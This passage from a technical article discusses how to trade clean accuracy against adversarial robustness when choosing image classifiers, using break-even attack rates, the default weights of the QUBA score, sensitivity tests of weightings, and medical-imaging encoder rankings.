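Two studies with different methods thus give nearly the same result for networks of the same design. If a buyer could use the best standard network instead, choosing the robust one gives up more clean accuracy, and the break-even share almost doubles.

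If a service receives 10,000 images a day and 200 of them are attacked, the average robust network makes 835 more errors on the ordinary images and 93 fewer on the attacked ones than a standard network of the same design. It is the worse choice if all errors are equally harmful. If an error on an attacked image is ten times as harmful, the 93 avoided errors are equivalent to about 930 ordinary ones. They then outweigh the 835 extra errors, and the robust network is slightly better.

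Ranking models by expected cost is also equivalent to ranking them by a weighted average of clean and robust accuracy, but here each weight is the share of inputs of that kind multiplied by the cost of misclassifying one. In this example the weights are 0.98 for clean accuracy and 0.02 × 10, or 0.20, for robust accuracy, so robust accuracy gets 17% of the total weight.

The same reasoning shows what attack rate QUBA's default weights imply. For a network with 80% clean accuracy, 0.11 of relative robustness is about nine points of robust accuracy. QUBA weights these nine points the same as one point of clean accuracy. That would be right if about 10% of images were attacked and errors on clean and attacked images were equally harmful. If robustness is measured with AutoAttack, the default weights would imply an attack rate of about 29%.

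### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that every attack is a white-box attack within 4/255, which is unrealistic for most systems. Real attackers often crop, blur or cover parts of an image, and a network trained against small pixel changes may be no better at resisting these. Suppose only one attack in ten is of the assumed kind, and both networks do equally well against the others. The break-even share then rises from 15% to 65% if all errors count equally, and from 1.8% to 15% if errors on attacked images count ten times as much.

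It also assumes that each attacker makes one attempt. An attacker who needs only one of three pictures to get past the average robust network would succeed about 90% of the time, if the three results are independent. Against such an attacker, the robust network's advantage shrinks from 47 points to 10.

A low attack rate measured before launch may not last, because more people will try attacks on the standard network if they keep succeeding. An evaluator can use a range of rates instead of one figure.

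Errors within each group also differ in how much harm they do. An ordinary error may be trivial or may mean a missed tumour, and an attacker will choose the error that benefits them most. The evaluator can account for this by weighting each kind of error by its harm and measuring how often it occurs.

Finally, individual networks can differ greatly from the averages. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that the change in clean accuracy compared with the same design ranged from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39 points. The evaluator should use figures for the candidate networks themselves, measured on images from the application.

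A service can use different models for different images. Suppose 2% of all images are attacked, and all of these come from new accounts, which upload a tenth of the images. Then 20% of the images from new accounts are attacked, which is above the break-even share for equal costs, so the service could send only new accounts' images to the robust network. Attackers might respond by using older accounts, so the service would need to keep measuring the attack rate in both groups.

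### Testing whether the choice survives other weights

An evaluator who can't estimate costs and uses a weighted score needs to know how far the weights can change before another network scores highest, which is easy to calculate for two networks. With all other QUBA weights at their defaults, adversarial robustness would need a weight of about 2.7 for the average adversarially trained network to overtake EVA02-B/14. This weight is eight times the default and 32% of the total. If shape bias were removed from the score, adversarial robustness would need 41% of the total weight.

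Changing the attack has a larger effect than changing the weights. The published comparison has no AutoAttack result for EVA02-B/14, but networks with the same kind of training average 0.07. If EVA02-B/14 matches that average, the required share falls from 32% to about 6%, barely above the default.

With more candidates, a program can draw many random sets of weights from the range the evaluator considers reasonable, recalculate the scores for each set and count how often each network scores highest. A network that scores highest 95% of the time is a safe choice within that range. If two networks each score highest about half the time, the measurements aren't enough to choose between them, and the evaluator has to think harder about how much each property matters.

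Lin and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 500 random sets of weights for the four properties and another 500 for the three parts of the formula. The top three encoders stayed the same in all 1,000 cases. The first 500 sets are a mild test, though, because the property weights affect only $S$, which makes up a quarter of the score.

A ranking that holds under different weights may still change on different data. When Lin and colleagues used two of the three datasets to predict the ranking on the third, the score never identified the best encoder, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.71. Further training can also change the ranking. After a short round of training, the same three encoders ranked highest, but BiomedCLIP dropped from fourth to thirteenth and LLaVA-Med rose from eleventh to fourth.

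### Published weights for particular applications

There is little support for using the weights in these studies as guides for a particular application. Hesse and colleagues chose their weights to balance groups of related properties, and they let users adjust them. Lin and colleagues propose weights for medical imaging but call them design parameters "rather than learned clinical utilities". Their tests show that the ranking is stable, but they did not derive the weights from harm to patients or the consequences of errors.

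Evaluators can also choose tests for each application without giving them numerical weights. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a program in which two language-model agents discuss which measures suit a given use. Given a melanoma classifier intended for smartphone cameras in rural clinics, the program selected measures including sensitivity (the share of melanomas found) and calibration. It found that modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. This approach helps an evaluator decide what to measure, but not how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

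Bunzel reports the loss of clean accuracy and the robust accuracy separately, arguing that any single score hides information. An evaluator who publishes a combined score should also give the separate results, so that readers with a different attack rate or different costs can calculate their own score.
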